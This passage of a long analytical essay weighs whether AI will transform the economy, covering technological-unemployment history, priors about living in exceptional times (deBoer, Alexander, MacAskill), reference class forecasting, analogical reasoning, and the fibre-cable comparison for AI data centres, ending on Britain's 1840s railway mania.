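Mokyr and colleagues explain that new work appeared partly because the early machines could replace only a limited range of human activities. The machines also created demand for people to do the rest, such as mechanics to repair them, supervisors to run the factories and accountants to manage much larger businesses. Above all, inventors created new products, which needed workers too. A weaver's child could become a telegraph operator, a job no economist could have predicted in 1800. In a summary for the London School of Economics, they write that forecasts of unemployment tend to consider only better ways of making existing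 products and so miss the jobs that new products bring.

This explanation is more useful than the list of failed predictions because it identifies what must stay true for the next one to fail too. People must still be better or cheaper than machines at enough of the new tasks. Early machines couldn't reason, read, hear or make quick decisions, and Mokyr and colleagues find it "frighteningly plausible that this time will be different" if AI and robots keep acquiring those abilities. They still consider permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely, because new products will keep appearing and people will keep some advantage over machines.

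### Why the same reasoning failed for horses

*Technological Progress Anxiety*, a reply published in September 2015 by the American economic research group Equitable Growth, criticizes the three historians for not discussing horses. Economists often argue that a new machine lowers prices, and that consumers then spend the money they save on other things, which creates work for whoever the machine displaced. Nothing in this argument is specific to people, so a century ago someone could have used it to argue that horses would always have enough work to earn their keep.

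The record would have supported that conclusion. Horses had stayed in use through decades of steam power, and railways had even added to their work, since horses carted goods to and from the stations. Then engines became small and cheap enough to pull carts and ploughs. The reply tentatively dates the peak of the American horse population to the 1910s. After that, an additional horse was often not worth the cost of its feed and care, and numbers fell sharply.

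People avoided this fate, according to Equitable Growth, because they could also sell their ability to control machines. Every source of power, from the watermill to the jet engine, had to be controlled, and only human brains could do this well. Each machine that replaced muscle therefore increased the demand for people to guide machines. The fear about AI is that machines can now take over the control as well.

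Mokyr and colleagues' main answer is the principle of comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, it is most efficient to use them where their lead is greatest and leave other tasks to people. This holds as long as machines are scarce, but it doesn't guarantee a living wage. If a machine that costs $2 an hour can do a worker's job, and employers can get as many as they want, nobody will pay the worker more than $2 an hour. Horses presumably kept a comparative advantage in some tasks too, but that work was worth less than their feed cost.

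Unlike horses, people can also learn new trades, own shares in the machines and vote for governments that tax the owners. Taxes and shares could protect people's incomes, but wouldn't keep them in work. Mokyr and colleagues themselves expect that some workers may need their wages topped up, and the greatest concern in the Equitable Growth reply is for people who own no property.

Ten failed predictions between Mortimer and Rifkin would therefore not be ten independent tests of whether machines can end work, because all of them concerned machines that needed human control. Laplace's 1 in 12 would apply only if machines still needed it. A better test is who does the new tasks a technology creates. If employers keep hiring people for them, what saved the weavers' children still works. But if machines take over the new tasks about as fast as they appear, the past two centuries are a poor guide,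 however many predictions failed in them.

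## Whether it is unlikely in advance that we live in exceptional times

Some sceptics argue that exceptional times are rare, so anyone who claims to live in one is probably wrong, whatever the technology. In *The Temporal Copernican Principle* (2024), the American essayist Freddie deBoer made this argument against Yuval Noah Harari, a popular historian who expects AI to transform the world. Modern humans have existed for about 250,000 years, and deBoer supposes they will last another 50,000. A long life covers 100 of those 300,000 years, so he argues that it probably won't overlap with the most important period in history.

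He gives the share as 0.33 percent, but 100 in 300,000 is 0.033 percent, or 1 in 3,000. The correct figure makes his argument look ten times stronger. But important periods take time, and if the most important one lasted 200 years, anyone born during it or in the century before could see part of it, which would raise the chance to 0.1 percent.

The principle is named after Copernicus, who helped to end the belief that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. deBoer thinks people make a similar mistake about time, because everyone experiences the world from their own place in it. He accepts that a period could be special, but says that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence. The bias he describes is a good reason to distrust the feeling that one's own era is special, but it isn't evidence that special eras are rare. He relies on the 1 in 3,000 figure to show that.

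### What the event is spread over

Alexander replied in *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* that this calculation works only for events that are equally likely in any year. The likelihood of other events depends on how many people are alive, or on how fast technology and the economy are advancing.

| What the event is spread over | Example | Chance that it falls in a present-day lifetime |
|---|---|---|
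| Years | The largest asteroid strike in human history | 0.03% |
| People who have ever lived | The life of the greatest playwright | About 7% |
| Technical and economic progress | The most important invention so far | About 15% |

The 7 percent is the share of all humans ever born who are alive now, a figure deBoer also mentions. The 15 percent is a rougher estimate. Alexander notes that annual world output rose from about $40 trillion to $120 trillion during deBoer's life, which is two-thirds of all the growth in history. But measured this way, a tractor that raises a harvest from 10,000 bushels to 10,100 counts for more than the invention of farming, if farming raised it from 10 to 100. He therefore uses logarithms, which count every doubling equally, and gets about 20 percent. He then does the same for productivity, because people who think progress has slowed usually cite it, and gets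 15 percent by eye from a paper.

The result depends on where history starts. One tripling of output is 20 percent of all the triplings only if there have been five, which puts the start at an economy of about $500 billion a year. Starting instead with a million prehistoric people who each lived on $1,000 a year reduces the share to about 9 percent, which is still more than 250 times deBoer's figure.

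For inventions, progress is clearly a better measure than years. Alexander points out that humanity probably came closest to destroying itself in 1983, when Soviet equipment wrongly reported an American missile attack and an officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. This happened within deBoer's lifetime, and nothing like it could have happened in 100,000 BC.

### From two revolutions to a 30 percent chance

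Alexander then asks how likely a lifetime is to include another change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. There have been two such changes so far, so if a lifetime contains 15 percent of all progress, it should contain 0.3 of them on average. Alexander treats this as a chance of about 30 percent.

With an average of 0.3 revolutions per lifetime, the chance of seeing at least one is slightly below 30 percent, because some lifetimes would contain more than one. If revolutions arrive independently, the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.3), or 74 percent, so the chance of seeing at least one is 26 percent.

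A more important assumption is that progress will continue. The 15 percent is based on growth that has already happened, mostly since the early 1980s. The chance of a revolution falls to 14 percent if the next lifetime brings half as much, and rises to 45 percent if it brings twice as much.

Two cases are also too few to establish a rate. The 95 percent confidence interval for a count of two runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, so the chance of a revolution in a lifetime could be anywhere from about 4 to 66 percent, even if the 15 percent is exactly right. The estimate also depends on which cases are included. Someone who counts only the industrial revolution as large enough would get 14 percent. Alexander's method therefore gives little support to 30 percent in particular, but it does show that the chance is far above 0.03 percent.

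### Whether earlier generations had as much reason

In his rejoinder, *To Learn to Live in a Mundane Universe*, deBoer objects that by this reasoning people in the 1810s, 1860s or 1910s had as much cause to think their times extraordinary. This is true, but many of them would have been right, such as a British weaver living through the industrial revolution in the 1810s.

deBoer's own history supports them. He compares an American who jumps from 1910 to 1960 with one who jumps from 1960 to 2010. During the first jump, most homes gain plumbing, electricity and a refrigerator, and the share of babies who die in their first year falls from about 15 percent to 2.6 percent. During the second it falls to 0.6 percent, and most household technology merely improves. If the century from 1870 to 1970 was as extraordinary as he says, someone who had applied his principle in 1870 would have been badly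 misled.

The comparison works better as evidence that progress has slowed, for which he also cites *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, a history by the economist Robert Gordon. He asks why progress shouldn't slow further if it has already slowed. Alexander's 15 percent reflects the slower growth of recent decades, but not any further slowdown.

deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy* (2025), adds that people in every era have expected a great rupture, and that the best bet is always that tomorrow will be more or less like today. But this bet would be excellent even if Alexander were right. An average of 0.3 revolutions in an 80-year life is about one per 97,000 days, so someone who bet against a revolution every morning would almost never lose, yet would still have a one in four chance of living through one.

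In February 2026, according to Kling's *AI and the Economy*, deBoer offered to bet Alexander that the economy would stay "normal" through February 2029, as measured by unemployment, output, wages and inequality. At a steady rate of 0.3 revolutions per lifetime, the chance of one beginning in any given three years is only about 1 percent. A win for deBoer would therefore be almost no evidence about Alexander's 30 percent, but it would be strong evidence against confident predictions that AI would upend the economy by 2029.

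### MacAskill's argument about false alarms

The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote that we live during the "hinge of history", a dangerous period that will decide humanity's long-term future. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, William MacAskill (2019) argued that this is very unlikely. He defines the most influential time as the one when a given amount of money or effort, spent directly on improving the distant future, would do the most expected good. The question matters to donors, who should save their money if a later time will be more influential.

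Civilisation could last for an enormous number of centuries, and only one can be the most influential. MacAskill suggests a prior of 1 in 100,000 that it is this one. He then considers how often an ordinary century would seem the most influential to people living in it. The early years of Christianity, the Reformation and the two world wars might all have seemed that way. Suppose that one ordinary century in 100 does, and that the most influential century certainly does. Out of 100,000 centuries, about 1,000 would then seem the most influential but not be, so people who believed they lived in the most influential century would be right about one time in 1,000. After allowing for some ways in which the present is unusual, MacAskill puts the chance that this century is the most influential at between 0.1 and 1 percent.

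*Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020), a later book chapter, makes the same argument about people instead of centuries. If 100 trillion people are still to come, the prior that we are among the million most influential is 1 in 100 million. To raise that to 1 in 10, we would need evidence about 10 million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. A medical trial that only just reaches the usual standard of significance provides a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about future technology could provide much stronger evidence than such a trial.

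He also calls the claim "fishy". Every order of a shuffled pack of cards is equally unlikely, but someone who deals the cards in perfect order should suspect that nobody shuffled them. Similarly, people who conclude that they are among the most influential who will ever live should suspect a mistake in their reasoning. His example is Li Si, an adviser in ancient China who urged his ruler to unify the country because this was the one moment in 10,000 ages. But people can exaggerate the importance of their time and still be right that it is unusually important. Li Si's ruler did unify China, and emperors governed it for most of the next two thousand years.

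### Replies to the low prior

In a comment on the 2019 post, the philosopher Toby Ord objected to spreading the probability evenly over all future centuries. Some decisive events, such as human extinction, can happen only once, so an early one rules out any later one, and earlier centuries should get a larger share. Ord applied Laplace's rule of succession to the roughly 2,000 centuries of human existence, which gives a 1 in 2,000 chance of such an event in the next century. He estimates that one in 20 of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so measuring in lives instead of years raises the chance to about 5 percent. His preferred variant of the rule gives 2.5 percent.

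MacAskill objected that, under this rule, the first human should have expected a 50 percent chance of being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions would follow. Ord replied that he would use the rule only for events that prevent later ones, or when nobody knows how many people will follow. The rule also fits the past badly, since it implies only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without such an event. Ord's 5 percent is therefore no more secure than MacAskill's 1 in 100,000, but the gap between them shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

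Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, found a different problem. MacAskill assumes that a vast number of people will follow us, whereas people who consider this era decisive usually fear that humanity won't survive it. If we are unsure of *N*, the number of people still to come, in millions, then the prior that we are among the million most influential is the average of 1/*N* over the possible futures, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the average *N*. A 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last generation would by itself make the prior at least 1 in 77,000. MacAskill had calculated 1 in a million trillion for a future of a trillion trillion people.

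This is a huge correction, but 1 in 77,000 is still small, and it comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out. It is relevant to warnings of extinction but hardly relevant to claims about economic growth.

MacAskill also argues that influence has grown with knowledge and will keep growing. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, and would have spent money on the future less wisely than we would. Mogensen notes that this makes people today more influential than all earlier generations, which is unlikely if we assume in advance that each generation so far had an equal chance of being the most influential. MacAskill still accepts it, on fairly ordinary historical evidence.

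Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), replies that this century is visibly unusual even without considering AI. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at this rate for more than about another 80 centuries. MacAskill considers rapid growth the best argument against his own view. If the economy grew 2 percent a year for 10,000 years, it would equal 10^19 of today's world economies for every atom in the galaxy.

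Karnofsky suggests a 10 percent chance that humanity will found a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within 10,000 years. Spread evenly over 100 centuries, that is a 1 in 1,000 chance for each century. He puts the chance that this is the most important century at 15 to 30 percent, at least 150 times as high, and acknowledges that he still has to justify the difference.

He also cites an Open Philanthropy report on when AI might match human abilities in general. It ignores the details of AI research and considers only how long people had tried, how much effort they had made, and that they had not succeeded by 2021. Its best guesses for the probability of success were 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Serious attempts began only in 1956, so the failures up to 2021 are only weak evidence that the task will take centuries.

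### How much evidence each prior requires

Each of these priors applies to a different claim, and people often use the lowest one to dismiss a much more modest claim. A technology could change the economy more than electricity did without making this the most important century in the history of the galaxy. The table shows how far evidence would move each prior.

| Claim | Prior | After evidence ten times as likely if the claim is true | Factor needed for an even chance |
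|---|---|---|---|
| We are among the million most influential people ever, with 100 trillion to come | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 million |
| An event equally likely in any year happens in our lifetime | 0.033% | 0.33% | 3,000 |
| A decisive event that can happen only once happens in the next century, by Ord's rule | 5% | 34% | 19 |
| The most important invention so far falls in our lifetime | 15% | 64% | 6 |
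| We live through another revolution as large as farming or industry | 26% | 78% | 3 |

Someone who starts at 26 percent should think a revolution probably won't happen but can't reasonably dismiss the idea, and a moderate amount of good evidence would make it more likely than not. Even after several impressive arguments, someone who starts at 1 in 100 million should remain doubtful.

MacAskill has since become much less sceptical. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said that people who reasoned from the details of a case had predicted the coronavirus pandemic, the growth of solar power and the progress of AI better than people who expected broad trends to continue. He admitted that his tally was informal, so he may have remembered the successes more easily than the failures. He also argued that investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy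 to a large one, which can happen only once, so AI should advance unusually fast while that growth lasts. This is a good reason to expect more progress in AI in this decade than in most others, but it doesn't show how much that progress will change the economy.

Direct observation can quickly overturn even a very low prior. Alexander gives the example of a newborn baby, whose chance of being in Los Angeles is about 0.05 percent until it sees the Hollywood sign through the hospital window. Suppose that one in ten babies born in Los Angeles can see such a sign, compared with one in 10 million born elsewhere. The sighting is then a million times as likely in Los Angeles, which raises the probability that the baby is there to 99.8 percent.

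Arguments about the future are seldom that strong, so the choice of prior matters much more before anyone can measure an effect than after it appears in the statistics. If a rich country's output per hour grew by 10 percent a year for a decade, its economists would agree that the times were exceptional, whatever prior they started with.

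## How to judge whether a past episode is a fair comparison

People usually base their initial expectations for a new technology on past cases that seem similar. Whether the comparison is fair depends on which outcome they want to predict and what caused that outcome in the past cases.

### The outside view

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) describes a team that was developing a course in judgement and decision-making for Israeli high schools in 1976. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who was on the team, asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take. The guesses ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert in curriculum development to think of other teams that had reached the same stage. The expert said that about 40 percent of them had given up and the rest had taken seven to ten years to finish. He also thought the present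 team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

A forecast based on the details of a project is an inside view, and one based on the outcomes of similar past cases is an outside view. The expert knew the facts needed for both, but didn't think of the other teams until Kahneman asked. Kahneman and Lovallo argue that this is typical, because decision-makers tend to treat each problem as unique.

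The story is only an anecdote, and Kahneman may have retold it because it turned out so neatly. Better evidence comes from public works. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, reports that railway projects cost 44.7 percent more than forecast on average and carried about half the expected passengers. He recommends a method called reference class forecasting, which has three steps:

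1. Find a class of similar past projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough for a real comparison.
2. Work out how the outcomes in that class were distributed.
3. Compare the new project with that distribution to find its most likely outcome.

A planner who estimates that a railway will cost $1 billion should therefore expect to pay about $1.45 billion, even without knowing what will go wrong. This correction works whether earlier planners were too optimistic or deliberately understated costs to win approval, because past overruns reflect both.

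Flyvbjerg accepts that the outside view may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any in the past, and that the right class is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies. He replies that most projects are new only to the people running them. This is true of building a data centre, so the outside view should help predict whether one will open on time. It helps much less in judging the claim that AI will change the economy more than anything before it, because that outcome would be unprecedented.

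### How each side can choose the class that suits it

Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the method in 1979. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) points out that the only rule they gave for building the class was to use similar cases. The lack of a more specific rule is manageable for railways, but for AI the choice of class largely determines the forecast.

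| AI as one more... | Past cases | What to expect from AI |
|---|---|---|
| Software product | Many thousands | It helps its users but has no visible effect on national output |
| General-purpose technology | Perhaps one or two dozen | It brings large gains, spread over decades |
| Change on the scale of farming | Two, farming and industry | The whole economy starts growing many times faster |

AI is software, it may well be a general-purpose technology, and it could matter as much as farming. A sceptic can therefore choose the top row and an enthusiast the bottom one, and both can claim to take the outside view. The bottom row has too few cases to give any rate, and although the top row has enough for a reliable one, most of its cases are things like payroll programs.

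Two of these classes also have an easily overlooked fault: their members qualify by how they turned out. A technology counts as a change on the scale of farming only once it has transformed the economy. Every member of that class has enormous effects by definition, so anyone who puts AI in it has assumed the answer. The same is true to a lesser extent of general-purpose technologies, which qualify by spreading across most of the economy. A sceptic who compares AI with "overhyped technologies" makes the same mistake by assuming that AI will disappoint.

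A fair comparison class has to be defined by features that people could observe before they knew the outcome. One example is all technologies that a tenth of adults were using within three years of release. The list would take work to compile and might be short, but the technologies on it could have had any outcome.

Someone who can't decide between the classes might take a weighted average of their forecasts. If they give the software class a weight of 60 percent, general-purpose technologies 35 percent and the farming class 5 percent, they get about a 5 percent chance that growth will speed up many times over. Almost all of that chance comes from the farming class's weight, which they chose by judgement, so averaging doesn't settle the disagreement over which class to use and makes it harder to see.

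### Whether to stop saying "outside view"

In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, recommends giving up the term “outside view”. He had heard someone argue that we must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen AI rapidly overtake human abilities. He thought this was backwards, since the outside view would work much better if such a takeover had happened many times.

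He had noticed people using "outside view" for many things besides reference classes, including extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and distrusting anything that sounds like science fiction. He had heard some people call one well-known forecast of AI progress an outside view and others call it an inside view. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses involved a reference class. He worried most that the good results of reference class forecasting lead people to trust other methods without good evidence for them. A person who says that "on the outside view" AI won't transform the economy may have studied dozens of cases, or may just find the idea weird.

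One reader replied that the psychologist Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments support the broader habit of consulting similar past cases. People who predict complicated political events purely from their own theories tend to do badly, so even a rough outside view can help. Tetlock's forecasters also had many possible classes of past cases to choose from for each question, and the best of them still forecast well.

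The same reader gave an example from AI. In the late 2010s, some people expected human-level AI soon because computers had just reached the power of an insect's brain and AI seemed about as clever as an insect. But Nick Bostrom had written in 1998 that AI reached roughly that level in the 1970s. Earlier experts had made the claim decades too soon, so it deserved more suspicion than it got.

Tetlock's results are good evidence that looking at past cases helps forecasters, but weaker evidence that people can choose the right cases for AI. His questions were mostly about events such as elections and coups, which have many precedents and outcomes that could be checked within a few years.

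A later review of Kokotajlo's post objected that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", and said it is enough to ask what someone means. Kokotajlo called this milder advice sensible but stood by the stronger version. In practice the two differ little, since either way the speaker has to name the class and say how many cases it contains.

### Base rates and single precedents

Much of what people call reference class forecasting is analogy, an argument from one or a few past cases. Kokotajlo credits this point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who suggested calling an argument an analogy if the new case differs from the past cases more than they differ from each other. Predicting when you will finish this year's Christmas shopping from when you finished in the past ten years is reference class forecasting, while predicting the future of AI from the history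 of the steam engine is analogy.

The number of cases also matters. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, says that 20 to 30 past projects are typically enough to start with. The railway, radio and internet booms are only three cases. They also became famous partly because they ended in crashes, so we can learn very little from them about how often booms crash.

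*Trouble with Cases*, a paper on law and regulation, makes a related criticism of policies that respond to one or a few events. Such events give regulators an imperfect picture of the cases the policy will cover. An event that makes the news is often unusual, so a rule designed around it may work poorly in ordinary cases.

An analogy with a single past case is most useful when it identifies a cause to look for, which a base rate can't do. A count of bridge collapses shows how often bridges fall, but a close study of one collapse can show which part failed and what to inspect on the next bridge.

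### Which likenesses count

Any two things are alike in some way. *Analogy, Expertise, and Experience*, a law review article, gives the example of a green hat and a green truck. A long list of similarities therefore proves nothing until someone shows they are relevant.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes an argument by analogy from 1785. The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid noted that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that some have moons. He concluded that they might well have living things too. Reid's facts were correct, but he had not shown that any of them was the reason for life on Earth.

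The philosopher Mary Hesse dealt with this problem in 1966 by separating two kinds of relation. One is the likeness between the cases, such as both planets having moons. The other is the connection within the earlier case, such as whether having a moon helps life to exist. She set three requirements for an acceptable analogy:

- The cases must share features that people can observe.
- In the earlier case, the shared features must be causally connected to the outcome.
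- The cases must not be known to differ in anything essential to that connection.

All three requirements are too strict. Mathematicians use analogies between things that nobody can observe. The causal requirement would have ruled out Benjamin Franklin's prediction in 1749 that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. Franklin listed twelve similarities between lightning and the electricity in his laboratory, including their colour, their crooked path and their ability to melt metal. He knew of no causal link between these features and the attraction to points, but they had occurred together so consistently that he expected them to do so again, and he was right. He also proposed an experiment to test his prediction. People who argue about the next twenty years of AI can't run such an experiment, so they have more need to know of a causal link.

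The third requirement is hard to apply because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. Trains and aeroplanes are very different machines, but that may not matter to someone comparing how their makers raised money.

Paul Bartha's 2010 theory keeps the useful part of Hesse's account in two conditions. First, the earlier case must have a clear connection, not necessarily causal, between the shared features and the outcome. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, which means there must be no critical disanalogy. A disanalogy is a difference that bears on whether to expect the same outcome.

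Under Bartha's conditions, an extra similarity can weaken an argument. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life could exist on Mars. Antarctica is more like Mars today, which is very cold, than Mars 3.5 billion years ago, which was warmer. But cold makes life harder, so the microbes are better evidence for life on ancient Mars. Counting similarities alone would wrongly favor present-day Mars.

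The argument that AI will transform the economy because it has a bubble, as the internet did, fails Bartha's first condition. The internet became important because people found it useful, not because share prices rose, although the rise helped to pay for some of the cables.

According to the encyclopedia, nobody has found an acceptable general rule for drawing conclusions from analogies. Many good analogies are meant only to show that an idea is worth investigating, and people go wrong when they treat one as proof that the idea is probably true.

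### How leaders misuse analogies

Governments have relied on analogies for some of their most serious decisions. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used interviews with senior officials and declassified documents to study how American leaders decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. The three most important analogies were the Munich agreement of 1938, which gave Hitler part of Czechoslovakia; the Korean War; and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in Vietnam in 1954.

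Khong found that officials used historical analogies to choose a policy as well as to sell it. The analogies helped them judge what was at stake and whether a policy would work. For example, according to notes on *Analogies at War*, the diplomat Henry Cabot Lodge told a meeting in July 1965 that staying out of Vietnam would be like appeasement at Munich. Sceptics think that leaders choose a policy for other reasons and use history only to sell it.

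Khong argues that leaders pick analogies by superficial similarities, and *Afghanistanization* (Hornstein, 2021) applies this argument to later American debates about Afghanistan. In 1965, most officials gave less weight to the French defeat in Vietnam than to Munich or Korea, even though the French had fought in the same country against much the same enemy.

Leaders also draw comparisons with the events they remember best. Mumford (2015), in *Parallels, prescience and the past*, lists the political scientist Robert Jervis's explanations for this, including personal experience, events that marked a whole generation, and the most recent war. Anthony Eden, the British prime minister during the Suez crisis of 1956, had been a politician during the appeasement of Hitler, and he compared Egypt's president Nasser with Hitler in a letter to President Eisenhower. An investor who lost money on internet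 shares in 2000 may likewise think of that crash first.

Donato (2024) suggests in *A Framework for Foresight* that policymakers use history "for support rather than illumination". According to Mumford, supporters of the Iraq war compared Saddam Hussein with Hitler, while opponents compared the war with Vietnam. Neither comparison could settle the argument, because each side had chosen the one that supported its conclusion.

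In their 1986 book *Thinking in Time*, the historians Richard Neustadt and Ernest May advised officials to write down how a past episode resembles the present case and how it differs before relying on the analogy. Officials should also separate what they know about the present from what is unclear and what they merely presume. One of the book's cases is the American swine flu campaign of 1976, when officials had the deadly pandemic of 1918 in mind. The new virus seemed to be related to the old one but had not been shown to spread widely, and a list of differences would have made that hard to overlook.

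Neustadt and May also admired a question that Russell Alexander, a public health specialist, asked during the planning. He wanted to know what new information would persuade the government to store the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone. Nobody had worked out an answer, and the government went ahead with the mass campaign.

### An experiment with structured analogies

Listing several analogies seems to improve forecasts, at least a little. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Some simply gave their judgement. Others listed as many analogies as they could, rated how similar each was to the conflict, and matched each analogy's outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator then derived the forecast from their answers.

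| Forecasts | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies | 46% |
| Structured analogies, from experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60% |

The unaided experts did only slightly better than chance. The procedure may have helped because an expert who has to list and rate several cases can't rely only on the first one that comes to mind. But more than half of the structured forecasts were still wrong. The 60 percent figure is hard to interpret, because experts who know several similar cases at first hand might have done better with any method. The results also come from only eight conflicts and may not apply to technology.

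The same procedure can go badly wrong when researchers choose or score the cases poorly. Green (2011) used it in *The Global Warming Alarm* to forecast the outcome of warnings about climate change. Experts and earlier publications had suggested 71 analogies, of which 26 met the study's criteria, including support from experts, politicians and the media. Green judged that none of the 26 alarms had been accurate, and so predicted that the climate change alarm would prove false and do harm.

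The statistician Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the general approach but disputed the scoring. He knew something about two of the 26 cases and thought Green had scored both wrongly. One was radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses. Green scored the warning about it as wrong in direction, as if radon prevented cancer, although the Environmental Protection Agency estimates that it causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the US. Gelman also doubted that risks as limited as radon were comparable with melting ice caps and flooded countries.

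Hansen and Tickner, by contrast, judged 28 of 88 supposed false alarms about health and the environment to be real risks. A rate of zero out of 26 therefore probably reflects the scoring more than the accuracy of environmental warnings. Even a fair rate could not have settled the matter, because the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature doesn't depend on how often people have been wrong about other dangers, and scientists can measure that effect directly.

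### Seven tests for an analogy

Hesse and Bartha's work suggests looking for causes, and the experience of politicians and forecasters suggests checking for convenient choices. Together they give a short list of tests for anyone who meets a historical comparison:

1. **Name the outcome.** What exactly does the analogy predict, for whom and by when?
2. **Say what caused it then.** Which features of the past case produced the outcome?
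3. **Check that the cause is present now.** Is there evidence for this beyond a general resemblance?
4. **List the differences that bear on the cause.** Other differences don't matter.
5. **Include cases where the outcome did not follow.** Did the supposed cause fail to produce it elsewhere?
6. **Try a rival analogy.** What would someone who disagrees compare it with?
7. **State what would show the analogy wrong.** This needs a measure and a date.

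An analogy that fails one of these tests may still be partly right. The tests are most useful for finding which part.

### Surplus cable and surplus data centres

People who defend heavy spending on AI often say that surplus fibre-optic cable stayed useful after the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, so surplus AI data centres will too.

The first step is to specify the outcome, because "stayed useful" could mean useful to the public or to the investors. The cable kept carrying traffic, but many of the companies that laid it went bankrupt, and later owners bought it for a fraction of its original cost. So the analogy can support the claim that society would get some lasting benefit from overbuilding, but not that the first investors would get their money back. It also doesn't show that AI will do what its makers promise.

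Several things kept the cable useful. Glass fibre lasts for decades, and unused cable costs little to leave in the ground. Much of the original expense was for trenches, which nobody had to dig again. Engineers could make an old strand carry many times more data by replacing the equipment at each end. Internet traffic also kept growing, so customers eventually bought the spare capacity.

Whether those causes are present now depends on the part of the data centre. The figures below are rough, and local conditions vary.

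| Part | Typical service life | What could end its use sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Buried fibre-optic cable | 25 years or more | Damage, or a route that nobody needs |
| Data centre building | 30 years or more | New chips that need more cooling or stronger floors |
| Power connection | 30 years or more | A remote site with no other customers |
| AI chips | About 5 or 6 years in company accounts | Newer chips that do more work with the same electricity |

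The power connection resembles the cable most closely. It is slow and expensive to build, lasts for decades, and can serve new equipment or even a different industry. The building is also a fair match, though it may need an expensive refit. The chips are more like the electronics at the ends of the cable, which telecoms companies have replaced several times since the crash.

This difference matters because chips and other computing equipment typically make up more than half the cost of an AI data centre. Suppose $100 spent on a cable network buys $80 of trenches and cable that last 25 years and $20 of electronics that last five. Suppose $100 spent on a data centre buys $60 of computing equipment that lasts five years, $20 of cooling and electrical gear that lasts 20, and $20 of buildings and power connections that last 40. If each part loses the same amount of value every year, after five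 years the cable network is worth $64 and the data centre about $33.

These figures are invented, but if the computing equipment lasted ten years instead of five, the data centre in the example would have about $63 left, almost as much as the cable network. The strength of the analogy therefore depends mostly on how long the chips stay worth using, and people disagree about that.

Chips would arguably stay in use longer in a glut. They rarely wear out within five years. Owners mostly replace them because newer ones make better use of a limited power supply, and after a crash there would be power to spare. If an old chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs about 12 cents an hour. Its owner would keep it on as long as customers paid more than that plus the other running costs. Better software can also get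 more work out of an old chip, much as new equipment did for old cable.

Even so, surplus computers have often not stayed useful. The expensive, specialised machines that ran AI programs in the 1980s still worked in 1987, but they lost their market that year, when ordinary computers could do the same work more cheaply. In the telecoms boom itself, the cable outlasted the electronics that companies bought with it.

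A sceptic might prefer to compare AI data centres with Bitcoin mines, which are warehouses full of chips that compete to earn digital currency. Newer mining chips use much less electricity for the same calculation, so owners scrap old ones after a few years. Some mining companies converted their sites to AI data centres because they already had large power connections. This comparison is also imperfect, because a mining chip can do only one kind of calculation and an AI chip can do many. But it supports the cable analogy for the power connections, which stayed useful, and not for the chips, which were soon scrapped.

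The cable analogy would be wrong about chips if, after a crash, owners switched off most five-year-old chips because they earned less than they cost to run. It would be wrong about the buildings and power connections if most surplus sites still had no tenant five years after the crash. Nvidia's A100, an AI chip released in 2020, was still in commercial use in 2025, which is slight evidence that chips last. But AI companies were short of chips at the time, so it doesn't show what customers would pay for an old chip in a glut.

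## What happened in the railway, radio and internet manias

The usual precedents for a technology boom are British railways in the 1840s, American radio in the 1920s, and the internet and telecoms in the 1990s. All three technologies became part of ordinary life, yet most people who bought shares near the top lost heavily. But the money came from different places and prices fell for different reasons, so they are precedents for different kinds of boom and bust.

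### Britain's railways in the 1840s

At the end of 1843 Britain had about 2,000 miles of railway, and the lines begun in the 1830s were starting to pay well. Supporters and critics of new lines mostly agreed that the railway network would one day be about as extensive as the toll roads, at 20,000 to 30,000 miles, but they disagreed about how quickly to build it. According to *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012), investors hoped for dividends of 10 percent a year when government bonds paid about 3 percent.

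The journalist Charles Mackay published *Extraordinary Popular Delusions*, still the most famous book on bubbles, in 1841. In October 1845, shortly after railway shares had peaked, he assured readers of his Glasgow newspaper that the South Sea scheme of 1720 had been a mania but that the foundation of railways was "broad and secure". He was one of a minority who expected well over 100,000 miles of line to be built, a forecast that even many enthusiasts thought was mad.

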